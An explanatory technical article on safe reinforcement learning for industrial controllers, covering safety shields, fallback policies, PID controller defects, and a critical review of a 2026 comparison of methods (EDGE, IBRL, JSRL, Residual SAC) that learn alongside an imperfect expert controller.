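# Safety shields and fallback policies for learned controllers when the expert is badly tuned, biased or noisy

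## Three jobs for an existing controller, and three ways it can be wrong

Many machines run on simple feedback controllers that engineers designed and tuned by hand, such as those that hold a furnace at its set temperature or keep an aircraft on its heading. These controllers work, but often fall well short of what the machine could do. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a controller by trial and error, can sometimes close that gap. The resulting *learned controller* is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from inspecting the network what it will do in a situation that training did not cover. The controller also makes errors while it is learning, and if it trains on a real machine, those errors happen on that machine.

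So engineers tend to keep the old controller and give it a new job. It can guide the learner during training. It can support a *shield*, a component that checks each proposed action against a safety requirement and blocks or replaces the actions that fail. Or it can serve as a *fallback policy*, a simpler controller that takes over once an operator or an automatic monitor flags the learned one as unreliable. Researchers call the old controller an *expert* if software can query it for an action in any state. Despite the name, its settings may be wrong for the machine, its commands may carry a constant offset, and its sensors may be noisy.

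### How reinforcement learning trains a controller

The program that learns, the agent, acts on its environment in discrete time steps. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the standard account. At each step the agent observes a *state* and chooses an *action*; the environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and issues a *reward*, which is a number. For a furnace the state might be a set of temperatures, the action the heating power, and the reward a number that grows as the temperature nears its target. A *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

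R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

A return is known only afterwards, so many methods also train a *critic*, a function that estimates the return that will follow from a state, or from an action in a state. Training then shifts the policy towards actions for which the critic estimates a high return. The training data come from a *replay buffer*, which stores each past step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

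*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) describes soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy network (the actor) alongside a critic. SAC reuses old steps from the buffer, so it needs less interaction with the machine. It also adds a reward bonus for keeping the policy's choices random, to encourage exploration and stable learning.

### What a guide, a shield and a fallback each need

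A mediocre expert can still be a useful guide. In *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026) trained controllers for Plane3DCircle, a task in which a simulated aircraft has to fly a circle at a set altitude. The score is the total reward over 10,000 steps, with a maximum of 10,000. Their expert, a conventional feedback controller they tuned with a standard automatic procedure, averaged 4,766. SAC alone finished at −6,099, but four of the five methods that let SAC use the expert finished above 9,200. The fifth, which could only add a bounded correction to the expert's command, finished at 3,211.

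In Berthelot and colleagues' own method, the learner can end up with twice the expert's score because it never has to imitate the expert's choices. The buffer records the action the aircraft executed and the reward that followed, so bad advice shows up as low reward and good advice as high reward. The expert must suggest an action in every state the learner visits and lead the learner to states worth learning from. However, the scores are returns and don't include a separate count of crashes.

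A shield needs a correct judgement about which actions lead to trouble that no later action can undo. An existing controller can supply part of that judgement. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, put such a check on a simulated car. Before the car executes an action, the software simulates that action followed by a fixed number of steps under a fallback policy. If the car stops in that simulation without hitting anything, it executes the action; otherwise, the fallback policy acts instead. (They call this a "safety filter" and reserve "shield" for checks built on a simplified model with finitely many states. The wider sense of "shield" covers both.) Their fallback was a trained network, but a hand-written braking rule could also serve, even though braking never gets the car to its destination.

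The fallback has the strictest job because nothing else can take over if it fails. It has to keep the system safe from whatever state it inherits, and engineers call a state *recoverable* if the fallback can do so with a stated probability. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in the *Communications of the ACM*, gives braking and landing as examples for a vehicle that has left the region its shield can protect. Landing is a sound choice for a drone above a field but a poor one above a river, so a fallback is safe only with respect to a set of starting states. When to hand over control is a separate design problem.

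A controller's record at its task is therefore good evidence of its value as a guide, but weak evidence of its value as a fallback.

### Blocking an action before or after the agent chooses

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In *pre-shielding*, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. In *post-shielding*, the agent chooses freely and the shield replaces the choice if it is unsafe; each replacement is called an *intervention*. Both require someone to have worked out which actions are safe, normally from a model of the environment.

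Alshiekh and colleagues, who called the two forms preemptive and post-posed, illustrate them with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must hold each new position for at least three seconds. If it opens at 94 litres and nobody draws water, the tank may be full three seconds later. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, and it forces the valve open when the level is below 4 litres. Between those limits the agent can act freely. It can learn, for instance, at which water level the heater uses the least energy, which the shield does not account for.

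At 95 litres with the valve closed, a pre-shield gives the agent only one action to choose from, "closed". A post-shield lets the agent propose "open" and sends "closed" to the valve. The effect on the tank is the same, but after a replacement the learning algorithm needs a reward for an action that was never carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either penalising the proposed action or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. Under the second rule the agent never learns that opening the valve at 95 litres is a mistake, and its finished policy may well keep proposing it. The penalty does not guarantee that the agent will stop proposing it either, so the shield has to stay in place after training under both rules.

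Pre-shielding avoids this bookkeeping but requires an algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* names two popular algorithms with versions that do, proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning. Such a list suits a valve that is either open or closed better than a throttle with a continuous range, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with its own benchmark tests, notes that researchers have mainly used pre-shielding in grid worlds and games. In the survey's tests, replacing an action outright after the policy had chosen it performed better than either pre-shielding or projecting the chosen action onto the set of safe actions. A post-shield also works with a policy that has finished training, which matters to anyone who did not train the policy themselves. Post-shielding is the more natural fit for the machines that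 hand-tuned controllers usually run, which have continuous controls, and the car experiment of Oh and colleagues uses it.

### One feedback loop, three defects

The hand-tuned controller is most often a PID controller. The initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms that it adds together:

u = k_p·e + k_i·∫e dt + k_d·de/dt

Here u is the command and e is the error, the target minus the measurement. The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to the error accumulated so far, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing. The constants that multiply these terms are the *gains*, and tuning means choosing them.

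The proportional term alone is enough to show what can go wrong. Take a system with one variable x, say the temperature of a room above the outside air, which obeys

x′ = −x + u.

Without heating, x decays to zero. Let the target be r = 1 and let the controller be u = K(r − x) + b, where K is the gain and b an offset that ought to be zero. At rest x′ = 0, so x equals u, and solving x = K(1 − x) + b gives

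x = (K + b)/(1 + K).

With K = 4 and b = 0, the room settles at 0.80, short of the target, even though nothing is broken. Holding the room at 0.80 takes a command of 0.8, and the controller only issues that command while an error of 0.2 persists. This shortfall comes from the structure of proportional control and is distinct from the defects below. The expert on Plane3DCircle also has a structural fault. Berthelot and colleagues point out that fixed gains cannot properly follow a constantly rotating heading, however carefully they are tuned.

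**Undertuning** means the controller's internal parameters are wrong for the system it runs on. If K is 1 where it should be 4, the room settles at 0.50. It also settles more slowly, because the loop's time constant, 1/(1 + K), rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

**Action bias** is a systematic offset in the commands. A heater that always delivers 0.25 more than it should has b = 0.25, and the room settles at 0.85 with K = 4. The offset shifts the room's resting temperature by b/(1 + K), so a weaker gain leaves more of it uncorrected. The shift is 0.05 at K = 4 and 0.125 at K = 1, where the room settles at 0.625. At both gains the offset brings the room closer to its target because it happens to push the right way. With b = −0.25, the room settles at 0.75 for K = 4 and 0.375 for K = 1.

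The word "bias" can confuse a reader who moves between the two literatures, because in control textbooks it can mean a term that someone sets, whereas action bias is an offset that nobody chose. *Proportional-only offset* writes the same equation with a term b that it calls the bias. Bernhardsson and Åström recount in *Control System Design* that before integral control, people adjusted this term by hand to remove the steady-state error. In the example, b = 1 would remove this error for any gain.

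**Observation noise** is random error in a measurement. If the noise in a thermometer reading has a standard deviation of 0.1, the proportional term multiplies that noise by K, so the command jitters with a standard deviation of 0.4 at K = 4 and 0.1 at K = 1. A Lund University lecture lists this as one of the two major drawbacks of feedback, along with the fact that feedback can make a system unstable.

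| Controller | K | b | x at rest (target 1) | Noise in the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 4 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| Action bias | 4 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| Undertuned | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Undertuned, with action bias | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.1 |

Changing the gain K reduces some of the defects and worsens others. Lowering K reduces the noise in the command but worsens tracking and makes the room more sensitive to bias. Raising it to 9 would bring the room to 0.90 but increase the noise in the command to 0.9, as large as the command itself.

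Berthelot and colleagues introduce all three defects deliberately. To undertune the expert, they perturb its calibrated parameters on a logarithmic scale during training, which amounts to multiplying them by a factor. For action bias, they draw a constant once per training run and add it to the expert's executed action at deployment. For observation noise, also at deployment, they add a fresh Gaussian error at every step to the observation that the agent receives. In the heated room, by contrast, the noise entered the expert's own measurement. A claim that a method "tolerates noise" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the learner, the expert, the shield or the fallback was reading the noisy sensor.

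### Why integral action removes a heater's offset and keeps a thermometer's

Adding an integral term changes how the controller responds to constant faults. Write y for the measured temperature and q for the accumulated error, so that q′ = r − y, and let the command be u = K(r − y) + k_i·q + b. The loop can come to rest only when q stops changing, which requires y = r. With an accurate thermometer, the room therefore settles at exactly 1, whatever b is. At b = 0.25, the integral term settles at 0.75, and the two add up to the command of 1 that the room needs. Boyd's *Integral action* gives the general rule that a controller containing an integrator rejects any constant disturbance at the system's input, as long as the loop is stable.

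Now suppose the heater works correctly but the thermometer reads 0.1 too high, so that y = x + 0.1. The integral term again drives y to 1, which leaves the room at 0.9. No choice of gains fixes this, because the loop controls the measurement and has no other information about the room. Integral action passes on the full sensor error, whereas the proportional controller with K = 4 passes on 80% of it (the room drops from 0.80 to 0.72). Detecting a sensor offset requires information from outside the loop, such as a second thermometer.

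Integral action has drawbacks. According to Boyd, too small an integral gain takes a long time to remove the error, and too large a gain makes the response oscillate or even go unstable. On a simulated heating plate, he tried gains from 0 to 8 and judged about 2 to be right. Removing the error in one variable can also leave an error in another. In a lecture example from MIT's *Introducing Integral-Based Control* (2025), a steady sideways drift pushes a vehicle off its line. The integral term brings the distance error to zero, but the vehicle then travels with a permanent heading error.

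A controller with an integral term can also suffer from *windup*. FBSwiki's *PID Control* explains that when an actuator reaches its limit, the error persists and the integral keeps growing, so the system must later overshoot to bring the integral back down. Similarly, if nobody resets the integral of an expert held in reserve, it keeps accumulating errors that the expert cannot correct while the learned controller drives the machine. The expert's first command after a handover may then be far off, even with perfect gains.

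### High return does not imply few violations

A *violation* is an event that breaks the safety requirement, such as a collision or an overflow, and the return may not reflect it. Suppose the heated room has a safety ceiling of 0.82 and the reward at each step is minus the distance from the target. At rest, the healthy proportional controller receives −0.20 a step and the undertuned one receives −0.50, and both stay within the ceiling. The controller with K = 4 and the biased heater receives −0.15, the best of the three, but is in violation for as long as it runs. It would therefore be useless as a fallback, even though it would be a slightly better guide than the healthy controller.

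Test suites for safe learning therefore measure safety separately from task performance. Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks, gives a reward for progress towards the goal and computes a separate cost for events such as touching a hazard or exceeding a speed limit, as *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes. An algorithm can do well on reward and still fail on safety. In the navigation tests of *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two established algorithms, PCPO and IPO, obtained better returns than their competitors but never found a policy that met the safety limit.

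Oh and colleagues saw the same separation in their car experiments, where the car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or crossing a wall. Plain SAC ended up with about the same return as SAC behind the simulation-based shield. The shielded runs had no violations over five random seeds, while plain SAC had many, even though each violation ended the episode and the agent lost all its later reward. Most of these violations came early in training, and the count levelled off as the policy improved. An engineer who looked only at the final returns would not have seen that training plain SAC on a real car would have caused repeated collisions.

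Making a controller safer sometimes lowers its return. In a demonstration from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone delivers parcels between buildings in gusty wind. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone take a longer route, which lowered its final reward. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk of a crash within 20 steps let the drone fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. Drones with these shields learned faster and earned more reward than the drone with no shield.

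## Choosing how a learner uses an imperfect controller

Reinforcement learning is slowest at the start, when the policy acts almost at random and may never reach a useful reward. An existing controller can shorten this phase, but copying it into the policy network and training the copy further may make the policy worse. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao et al., 2022) reports a similar experiment, in which a policy already trained to a medium level got worse when training continued with a new critic. The untrained critic gave poor estimates, and the policy was trained on them.

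Many methods therefore leave the expert outside the network and query it for actions. Researchers proposed these methods separately and tested them on different benchmarks, so their published scores are little help in choosing between them. In a May 2026 paper, Berthelot, Preux and Akrour rebuilt five of them, including their own method, EDGE, on the same base algorithm, SAC.

Below, a_E is the expert's proposed action, a_L is the learner's, and Q(s, a) is the critic's estimate of the return after taking action a in state s.

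### Letting the critic pick the action

Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, developed IBRL for robot arms. Their expert was a network that imitated a few demonstrations, between 3 and 50 depending on the task. At every step the expert and the learner each propose an action, and the robot executes the one with the higher critic score:

a = argmax of Q(s, a) over {a_E, a_L}

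IBRL also uses the expert to train the critic. A critic learns by *bootstrapping*: it moves its estimate for one step towards the reward that followed plus its own discounted estimate for the next state. Ordinarily the estimate for the next state assumes that the learner will act there. IBRL assumes that the better of the two proposals will be executed, so the critic moves Q(s, a) towards

y = r + γ · max{Q(s′, a_E′), Q(s′, a_L′)}

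where s′ is the next state. A state from which the expert would succeed then gets a high value even while the learner would still fail there.

The expert influences the policy only through the critic and the data. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends the method to teams of robots, points out that the expert's action never enters the loss that trains the policy. That loss therefore doesn't push the learner to imitate the expert, whether the expert is good or bad.

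In the hardest real-robot test, an arm had to hang a soft cloth on a hook. After 30,000 steps of practice, IBRL succeeded in 85% of 20 trials, against 65% for the imitation policy alone. Two other methods that learned from the same demonstrations did worse than the imitation policy. In simulation, Hu and colleagues tested IBRL without each of its two uses of the expert. Removing the expert from the choice of action lowered performance, and removing it from the critic's target lowered performance more.

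### Handing over control from expert to learner

In jump-start reinforcement learning (JSRL), the expert acts for the first h steps of each episode and the learner acts for the rest. In the curriculum version, h starts at the full length of the episode and shrinks each time the combined performance reaches a threshold. The learner therefore practises the end of the task first and takes over earlier and earlier until it does the whole task alone.

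The combination lock in Uchendu and colleagues' theoretical analysis shows why this helps. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions each, and only the right action at every step leads to the reward. Random choices succeed about once in a million attempts. An expert that picks correctly 90% of the time succeeds in only 12% of attempts, but it reaches the last step in 13.5% of them. From there, the learner has only one choice to get right.

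The analysis makes this precise by requiring that, at every step, the expert visits each state at least 1/C times as often as the optimal policy does, for some constant C. In the example, C is about 7. If this condition holds, the experience needed grows polynomially with episode length, whereas simple random exploration can need exponentially more. The condition only restricts how often the expert visits states, so the expert can choose bad actions in every state as long as it still reaches, often enough, the ones the optimal policy visits.

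Results from a simulated grasping task support this. The robot had to pick up one particular object from a table, and the guide was a policy that imitated successful demonstrations. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 20 to 20,000 raised the guide's success rate from 5% to 48%, but raised the learner's only from 54% to 55%. Without a guide, but with the demonstrations in its replay buffer, the same learning algorithm reached 29% with 20 demonstrations and 27% with 20,000.

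Coverage also determines when JSRL fails. Uchendu and colleagues give the example of a maze guide that never moves. It doesn't bring the learner to any new states and wastes part of every episode until the curriculum ends, so learning may be slower than with random exploration.

In Berthelot and colleagues' second version, JSRL-training-time, the expert controls the machine for a fixed first part of training, and then the learner takes over permanently. The learner gets only the data in the replay buffer from the expert, so the method is sensitive to how well the expert was tuned when it produced those data. The original JSRL paper does not include this version. Its variants are the curriculum and a version that draws h at random.

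### Adding a bounded correction

In residual methods, the learner outputs a correction δ, and the machine executes the sum a_E + δ rather than choosing between two proposals. The motivation in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018) is that a conventional controller can handle the part of the task that engineers can solve in advance, while the learned part deals with friction and contacts. In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on six simulated manipulation tasks with faults that included sensor noise and miscalibrated controllers. Residual learning consistently improved on the initial controller and solved long tasks with rare rewards on which reinforcement learning alone failed.

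In Residual SAC, the version that Berthelot and colleagues tested, the learner's correction δ has a maximum size, and the software clips the sum of δ and the expert's command to the actuator's range. When δ = 0, the machine behaves exactly as it did under the expert alone, so training can start from the expert's level. The bound on δ also limits how far the learner can depart from the expert. For example, if a throttle runs from −1 to 1 and the bound is 0.3, the learner can reach only settings between −0.5 and 0.1 when the expert commands −0.2.

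### A random gate on pessimistic scores

EDGE, like IBRL, compares the two proposals at every step, but it changes both the scores and the rule for choosing. It trains a small ensemble of critics and gives each action a pessimistic score,

L(s, a) = μ(s, a) − κ·σ(s, a)

where μ is the average of the critics' estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and κ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an action. This is a lower confidence bound. The expert's action is then executed with probability

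p = 1 / (1 + exp(−[L(s, a_E) − L(s, a_L)] / τ))

and the learner's action otherwise. The *temperature* τ controls how random the choice is. As τ approaches zero, the higher score always wins, and a large τ brings the choice close to a coin toss.

Suppose the critics give the expert's action an average value of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the learner's action an average of 11 with a standard deviation of 2. IBRL's rule, applied to the averages, would execute the learner's action. For the aircraft task, an automatic search chose κ = 4.05 and τ = 8.51. With these settings, the expert's action scores 5.95 and the learner's scores 2.90, so the expert acts 59% of the time. For a water-tank task, the search chose κ = 0.12 and τ = 1.64, and the expert would act 37% of the time. The same critics can therefore favour either action, depending on κ and τ, which have to be tuned.

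Hu and colleagues' IBRL paper already describes a "soft" variant that picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ). With two candidates, this is the EDGE formula with κ = 0 and τ = 1/β. *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents the same variant as a way to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum. EDGE adds the pessimism and leaves the expert out of the critic's target.

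It also adds the expert's internal state to the networks' inputs. A PID controller's commands depend on its accumulated error, so they can differ even when the outside observations are the same. Without this state, the critic cannot predict the expert's next command.

*Learning When to Trust the Expert for Guided Exploration in RL* proposes a high-level policy that learns whether to follow the expert or the learned controller. The method uses the expert only to guide exploration during training.

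### Four tasks with modest experts

Berthelot and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated tasks. The ceiling in the table is the highest possible reward per step times the number of steps.

| Task | What the controller must do | Controls | Steps per episode | Expert's return | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane3DCircle | Fly a circle of random radius at a set altitude | 3 | 10,000 | 4,766 | 10,000 |
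| FourTank | Hold the water level in two of four connected tanks | 2 | 500 | 246 | 500 |
| GlassFurnace | Track temperatures in a furnace with several heating zones | 4 | 5,760 | 4,315 | 5,760 |
| CheetahRun | Make a simulated cheetah run forward | 6 | 1,000 | 291 | 1,000 |

Berthelot and colleagues used PID controllers as the experts for the first three tasks and tuned them with relay autotuning, a standard procedure from the 1980s. A relay switches the actuator between two settings so that the system oscillates steadily. The size and period of the oscillation give the gain at which the loop would become unstable, and published rules convert those two numbers into PID gains. They repeated this at eight operating points and kept the gains from the middle one. The procedure doesn't use the reward, so it gives the expert no information about the learning problem.

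The cheetah's expert is a pattern generator that drives six joints with sine waves and uses no measurements. An evolutionary search tuned its 13 parameters directly on the return, which rose from 91.5 to 221.8. The table of experts in the same paper lists a return of 291, and Berthelot and colleagues do not explain the difference.

They say they are not specialists in controller tuning and expect that a specialist could build a better expert for every task. Their experts still suit the purpose, because a plant operator considering adding reinforcement learning probably has a controller of about the same standard. However, the results cannot show how well the methods would work with a finely tuned expert.

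Each run lasted a million steps, which is only 100 full-length flights on Plane3DCircle but 2,000 episodes on FourTank. Berthelot and colleagues tuned each method's settings with 30 trials per task, then trained it with 100 random seeds on the PID tasks and 50 on CheetahRun. This is far more than the three to five seeds common in the field and lets them detect small differences.

Each method's score is the interquartile mean over seeds, which drops the best and worst quarters and averages the rest. A few extreme runs cannot distort this mean, so it suits comparisons of typical performance, but it also hides rare catastrophic failures. On Plane3DCircle, the worst 25 of a method's 100 trained controllers could crash on every flight without changing its score.

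### Results with an unmodified expert

Returns on different tasks have different scales, so Berthelot and colleagues define *expert-normalized advantage* (ENA):

ENA = (J − J_exp) / (J_ref − J_exp)

Here J is the method's return, J_exp the expert's and J_ref the ceiling. The score is 0 at the expert's return and 1 at the ceiling. On Plane3DCircle the gap between expert and ceiling is 10,000 − 4,766 = 5,234. The best method's return of about 9,651 is 4,885 above the expert's, so its score is 4,885/5,234 = 0.93. Residual SAC's return of 3,211 is 1,555 below the expert's, so its score is −0.30.

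| Task | Controller | Return | ENA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane3DCircle | SAC alone | −6,099 | −2.08 |
| | Residual SAC | 3,211 | −0.30 |
| | Expert | 4,766 | 0 |
| | EDGE | 9,318 | 0.87 |
| | IBRL | 9,499 | 0.90 |
| | JSRL-training-time | 9,638 | 0.93 |
| FourTank | IBRL | 239.7 | −0.02 |
| | SAC alone | 244.0 | −0.01 |
| | Expert | 246 | 0 |
| GlassFurnace | Expert | 4,315 | 0 |
| | SAC alone | 5,405 | 0.75 |
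| | IBRL | 5,413 | 0.76 |
| CheetahRun | Expert | 291 | 0 |
| | Best method | about 810 | about 0.73 |

JSRL-curriculum also finished above 9,200 on Plane3DCircle. The best method's CheetahRun figure is inferred from the statement that the expert reaches 36% of it.

The aircraft is the only task in the table where the expert made a dramatic difference. The four best methods on that task all beat plain SAC by much more than they differ from each other. An engineer with a similar task would gain far more from using the expert at all than from choosing the best of the four.

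On FourTank and GlassFurnace, plain SAC did about as well as IBRL. An expert is most useful as a guide when exploration is the bottleneck, such as when an aircraft can crash before earning any reward. In a tank system where episodes cannot end early, the learner collects informative data whatever it does.

The ENA scores look more precise than they are, because the expert's return is itself an estimate. Berthelot and colleagues measured it over 16 to 20 seeds, and on Plane3DCircle the standard deviation across seeds was 89% of the mean, which gives a standard error of about 1,000 points. If the expert's return were higher or lower by that amount, a method with a return of 9,651 would still score between 0.92 and 0.94, but Residual SAC would score anywhere from −0.09 to −0.60. The scores also compare the expert's plain mean with the methods' interquartile means, and these two measures can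 differ a good deal when some flights end in an early crash.

### The critic blind spot

IBRL's rule for choosing actions can leave the critic's mistakes about the learner's actions uncorrected. Suppose that in some state the expert's action is worth 10 and the learner's is worth 12, but the critic wrongly puts the learner's at 9. The machine executes the expert's action, which gives the critic more evidence that this action is worth 10 but no new evidence about the learner's. The estimate of 9 therefore stands, and the machine chooses the expert's action again on the next visit. Berthelot and colleagues call this a *critic blind spot*. The machine misses the better action, and training suffers too, because it improves the policy by following the critic's scores for the learner's own actions, which no longer get corrected.

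A random gate provides some of that evidence because it sometimes chooses the learner's action. With τ = 1 and no pessimism, the learner's action still has a 27% chance of being chosen when the gap is 1 in the expert's favor. Once the critic's estimate reflects the action's return of 12, the gap reverses and the chance of choosing the expert's action falls to 12%.

Hu and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that if the critic stores a separate value for every state and action, the best action's value may never be updated when it starts below the value of the expert's action. They proposed a soft variant to address this, and found that it worked better than the standard variant when the learner reads measurements instead of camera images. All four tasks here use measurements, so the soft variant would have been the stronger baseline for EDGE. The standard variant did well with camera images,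 possibly because every update to a large image network also changes the values of many similar inputs.

Berthelot and colleagues expect the blind spot to matter most when the expert is strong, since the expert then keeps winning the comparison. They tested this directly on FourTank, where IBRL finished 4.3 points (1.8%) below plain SAC. If the two methods were equivalent, a gap at least this large in this direction would arise about 3% of the time. They left the test out of their main set of comparisons and acknowledge that the result would not have been significant after the usual correction for running many tests. In the same test on GlassFurnace, IBRL finished 8 points above SAC, a small (0.15%) but consistent difference. They then narrowed the prediction to experts that reach at least 90% of what reinforcement learning achieves, a threshold based on two tasks, one on either side of it.

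Their other evidence is an experiment on Plane3DCircle that varied the gate and the score separately. It used 50 seeds and stopped at 300,000 steps.

| | Higher score always wins | Random gate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critic score | 2,293 | 6,109 |
| Pessimistic score | 5,468 | 6,230 |

The top left cell uses IBRL's way of choosing actions and performs by far the worst. A random gate alone adds 3,816 points and pessimism alone adds 3,175, but once either is in place the other adds little. Berthelot and colleagues accept that either change is nearly sufficient, which does not fit their statement elsewhere that removing the random gate lowers EDGE's return by about 70%. Removing only the gate lowers it by 12%, while the top left variant, which also drops the pessimism, lowers it by 63%.

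The experiment is weaker evidence for a blind spot than it first appears. The large effect occurs with a weak expert, although the theory predicts trouble with strong ones. On FourTank, where the expert is strong, the four combinations scored too closely to tell apart. On Plane3DCircle, the order had reversed by the end of the full million-step runs, with IBRL at 9,499 and EDGE at 9,318, so the low score at 300,000 steps suggests slower learning. The settings may also account for part of that low score, because the variants used values that the search had chosen for EDGE.

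The random gate guarantees only weakly that the learner will get to act. Berthelot and colleagues prove that if the difference between the two scores never exceeds some limit, the learner's action has at least a fixed chance of being executed in every state the machine visits. That chance depends heavily on the limit. At the aircraft's τ of 8.51, a difference of 10 leaves the learner 24% of the steps. A difference of 100, which is possible when each step earns up to 1 and γ is 0.99, leaves it about one step in 127,000, or eight steps in a whole training run. The learner therefore can't be shut out permanently, but it could be shut out for longer than training lasts. Berthelot and colleagues recommend logging how often the gate picks the learner as a diagnostic.

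Hu and colleagues found that including the expert in the critic's target was the more valuable of IBRL's two uses of the expert, while Berthelot and colleagues attribute most of the FourTank deficit to it. The tasks probably explain the difference. Hu's robots received a reward only at the end of a successful attempt, so without the expert's help the critic had almost nothing to learn from. FourTank gives a reward at every step and SAC solves it without an expert, so the expert's estimates have little to add. The FourTank deficit of 4.3 points, with a standard error of about 2, is also too small to divide reliably between two causes.

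### Residual saturation

Residual SAC did badly on the aircraft because the autopilot's fixed gains cannot follow the rotating heading, so its commands are often far from the right ones. If the right command lies outside the band around the expert's command, the learner cannot reach it, however long it trains. Berthelot and colleagues call this *residual saturation*. They also report a 9% shortfall for Residual SAC on CheetahRun, which has the weakest expert of the four.

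The same bound helps when the expert is strong. On FourTank, the learned correction shrinks towards zero and the controller performs at the expert's level from the first step. The other methods need hundreds of thousands of steps to reach that level, which on a real plant would mean weeks of bad output.

Saturation explains why Residual SAC stays so far below 9,600, but not why it finished below the expert, since a correction of zero is always available and would have scored the expert's 4,766. The expert's true average may be lower than that, given the standard error of 1,000, or training may have produced corrections that made the autopilot worse. Comparing the trained controller with the same controller at δ = 0, on the same flights, would show which explanation is right. This check takes little work for anyone who uses a residual method.

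This failure is consistent with the good results of Silver and colleagues, who describe their starting controllers as good but imperfect. A moderate correction can repair such a controller. Before choosing a residual method, an engineer should estimate how far the expert's commands are from good ones. If the gap is a large part of the actuator's range, the bound on the correction has to be wide, which gives up most of the protection that the expert provided.

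### What expert quality is a percentage of

Berthelot and colleagues rate an expert as weak or strong by its *expert quality*, which is the expert's return divided by the return of SAC trained without an expert. They report 98% for FourTank, 80% for GlassFurnace, 50% for Plane3DCircle and 36% for CheetahRun.

These percentages do not follow from the definition. On Plane3DCircle, SAC's return is −6,099, and dividing 4,766 by that gives −0.78, which makes no sense as a measure of quality. The reported 50% requires dividing by the best method's return, about 9,650. On FourTank, the defined ratio is 246/244.0, or 101%, and the reported 98% again requires a better method's return, about 251. On GlassFurnace, the two denominators are almost equal, so they give nearly the same percentage. One table in the appendix labels the percentages as shares of the "best RL" result, which contradicts the definition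 in the main text.

The choice matters because expert quality is supposed to help an engineer pick a method before training. One pilot run gives the return of SAC alone, and Berthelot and colleagues suggest making it about a tenth of the full length. Finding the return of the best method requires training all of them, which is too late for a prediction to help. But on a task like Plane3DCircle, where an expert helps most, the pilot run would give a meaningless estimate of expert quality. Berthelot and colleagues advise treating an unknown expert quality as low, which would have been right here.

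Another weakness of a ratio of returns, whichever denominator one picks, is that it changes if a constant is added to the reward. Suppose CheetahRun gave an extra reward of 1 at every step. Each episode has 1,000 steps, so every controller's return would rise by 1,000 and the ranking of controllers would stay the same. But the expert's quality would rise from 36% (291/810) to 71% (1,291/1,810), which would make a weak expert look decent although the cheetah runs exactly as before.

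ENA does not have this problem, because the constant cancels in both of its differences, but its ceiling assumes the maximum reward at every step, including the first steps, when the tanks are still at the wrong level. On FourTank, both the expert and SAC reach about 49% of the ceiling, and nobody knows how much of the rest any controller could reach. Three of the tasks come from Berthelot's *TargetGym* (2025), which also supplies a second expert for every environment, a model-predictive controller that plans ahead with the simulator's equations. This controller is too slow for real-time use but close to optimal, so its return would be a more realistic reference than the theoretical maximum, and engineers could compute it before any learning starts.

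### The GlassFurnace expert and a test called pre-registered

Berthelot and colleagues write that no method beat the expert on FourTank or GlassFurnace within a million steps, and they advise deploying the expert directly in such cases. Their table supports the claim for FourTank, but their GlassFurnace numbers contradict it. The expert's return there is 4,315, while SAC alone reached 5,405 and IBRL reached 5,413, both 25% higher. The expert quality of 80% also implies that some method beat the expert, because an unbeaten expert would score at least 100%.

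Noise is unlikely to explain the gap of about 1,100 points on GlassFurnace, since the expert's return has a standard error of 400 to 500. The expert's and the methods' figures may come from different versions of the task. The paper gives GlassFurnace four controls, but *TargetGym* lists its furnace with only one, the fuel flow, and includes it among the environments that still need work. Until someone reruns the expert and the learners on the same version, the furnace is poor evidence for any claim about strong experts. Without the furnace, FourTank is the only task that supports the advice to keep the expert and skip the learning.

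It is also unclear whether the FourTank test was planned in advance. In the main text, Berthelot and colleagues write that they identified each failure mode *post hoc*, that is, after seeing the results. In the paper's checklist, they call the test of IBRL against SAC "pre-registered", which normally means that the hypothesis and analysis were recorded before anyone saw the data. The checklist doesn't mention a registry or a date. Both descriptions could be true if they spotted the pattern in early runs and then settled on the test before the final ones. But if they used the same runs to form and test the hypothesis, the chance of a false alarm is higher than 3%. This doesn't affect the claim that Residual SAC falls behind on the aircraft, because a gap of 6,000 points over 50 seeds is clear without a sensitive test.

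### Costs that do not appear in the returns

When several methods achieve similar returns, the choice can depend on whether the finished controller still needs the expert. JSRL produces a learned controller that works alone. IBRL's controller needs a proposal from the expert at every step, and a residual controller cannot work without its expert. Operators who hope to retire a plant's old controller, or who doubt the plant's sensors, would therefore prefer JSRL. How well each method copes with a faulty expert is a separate question.

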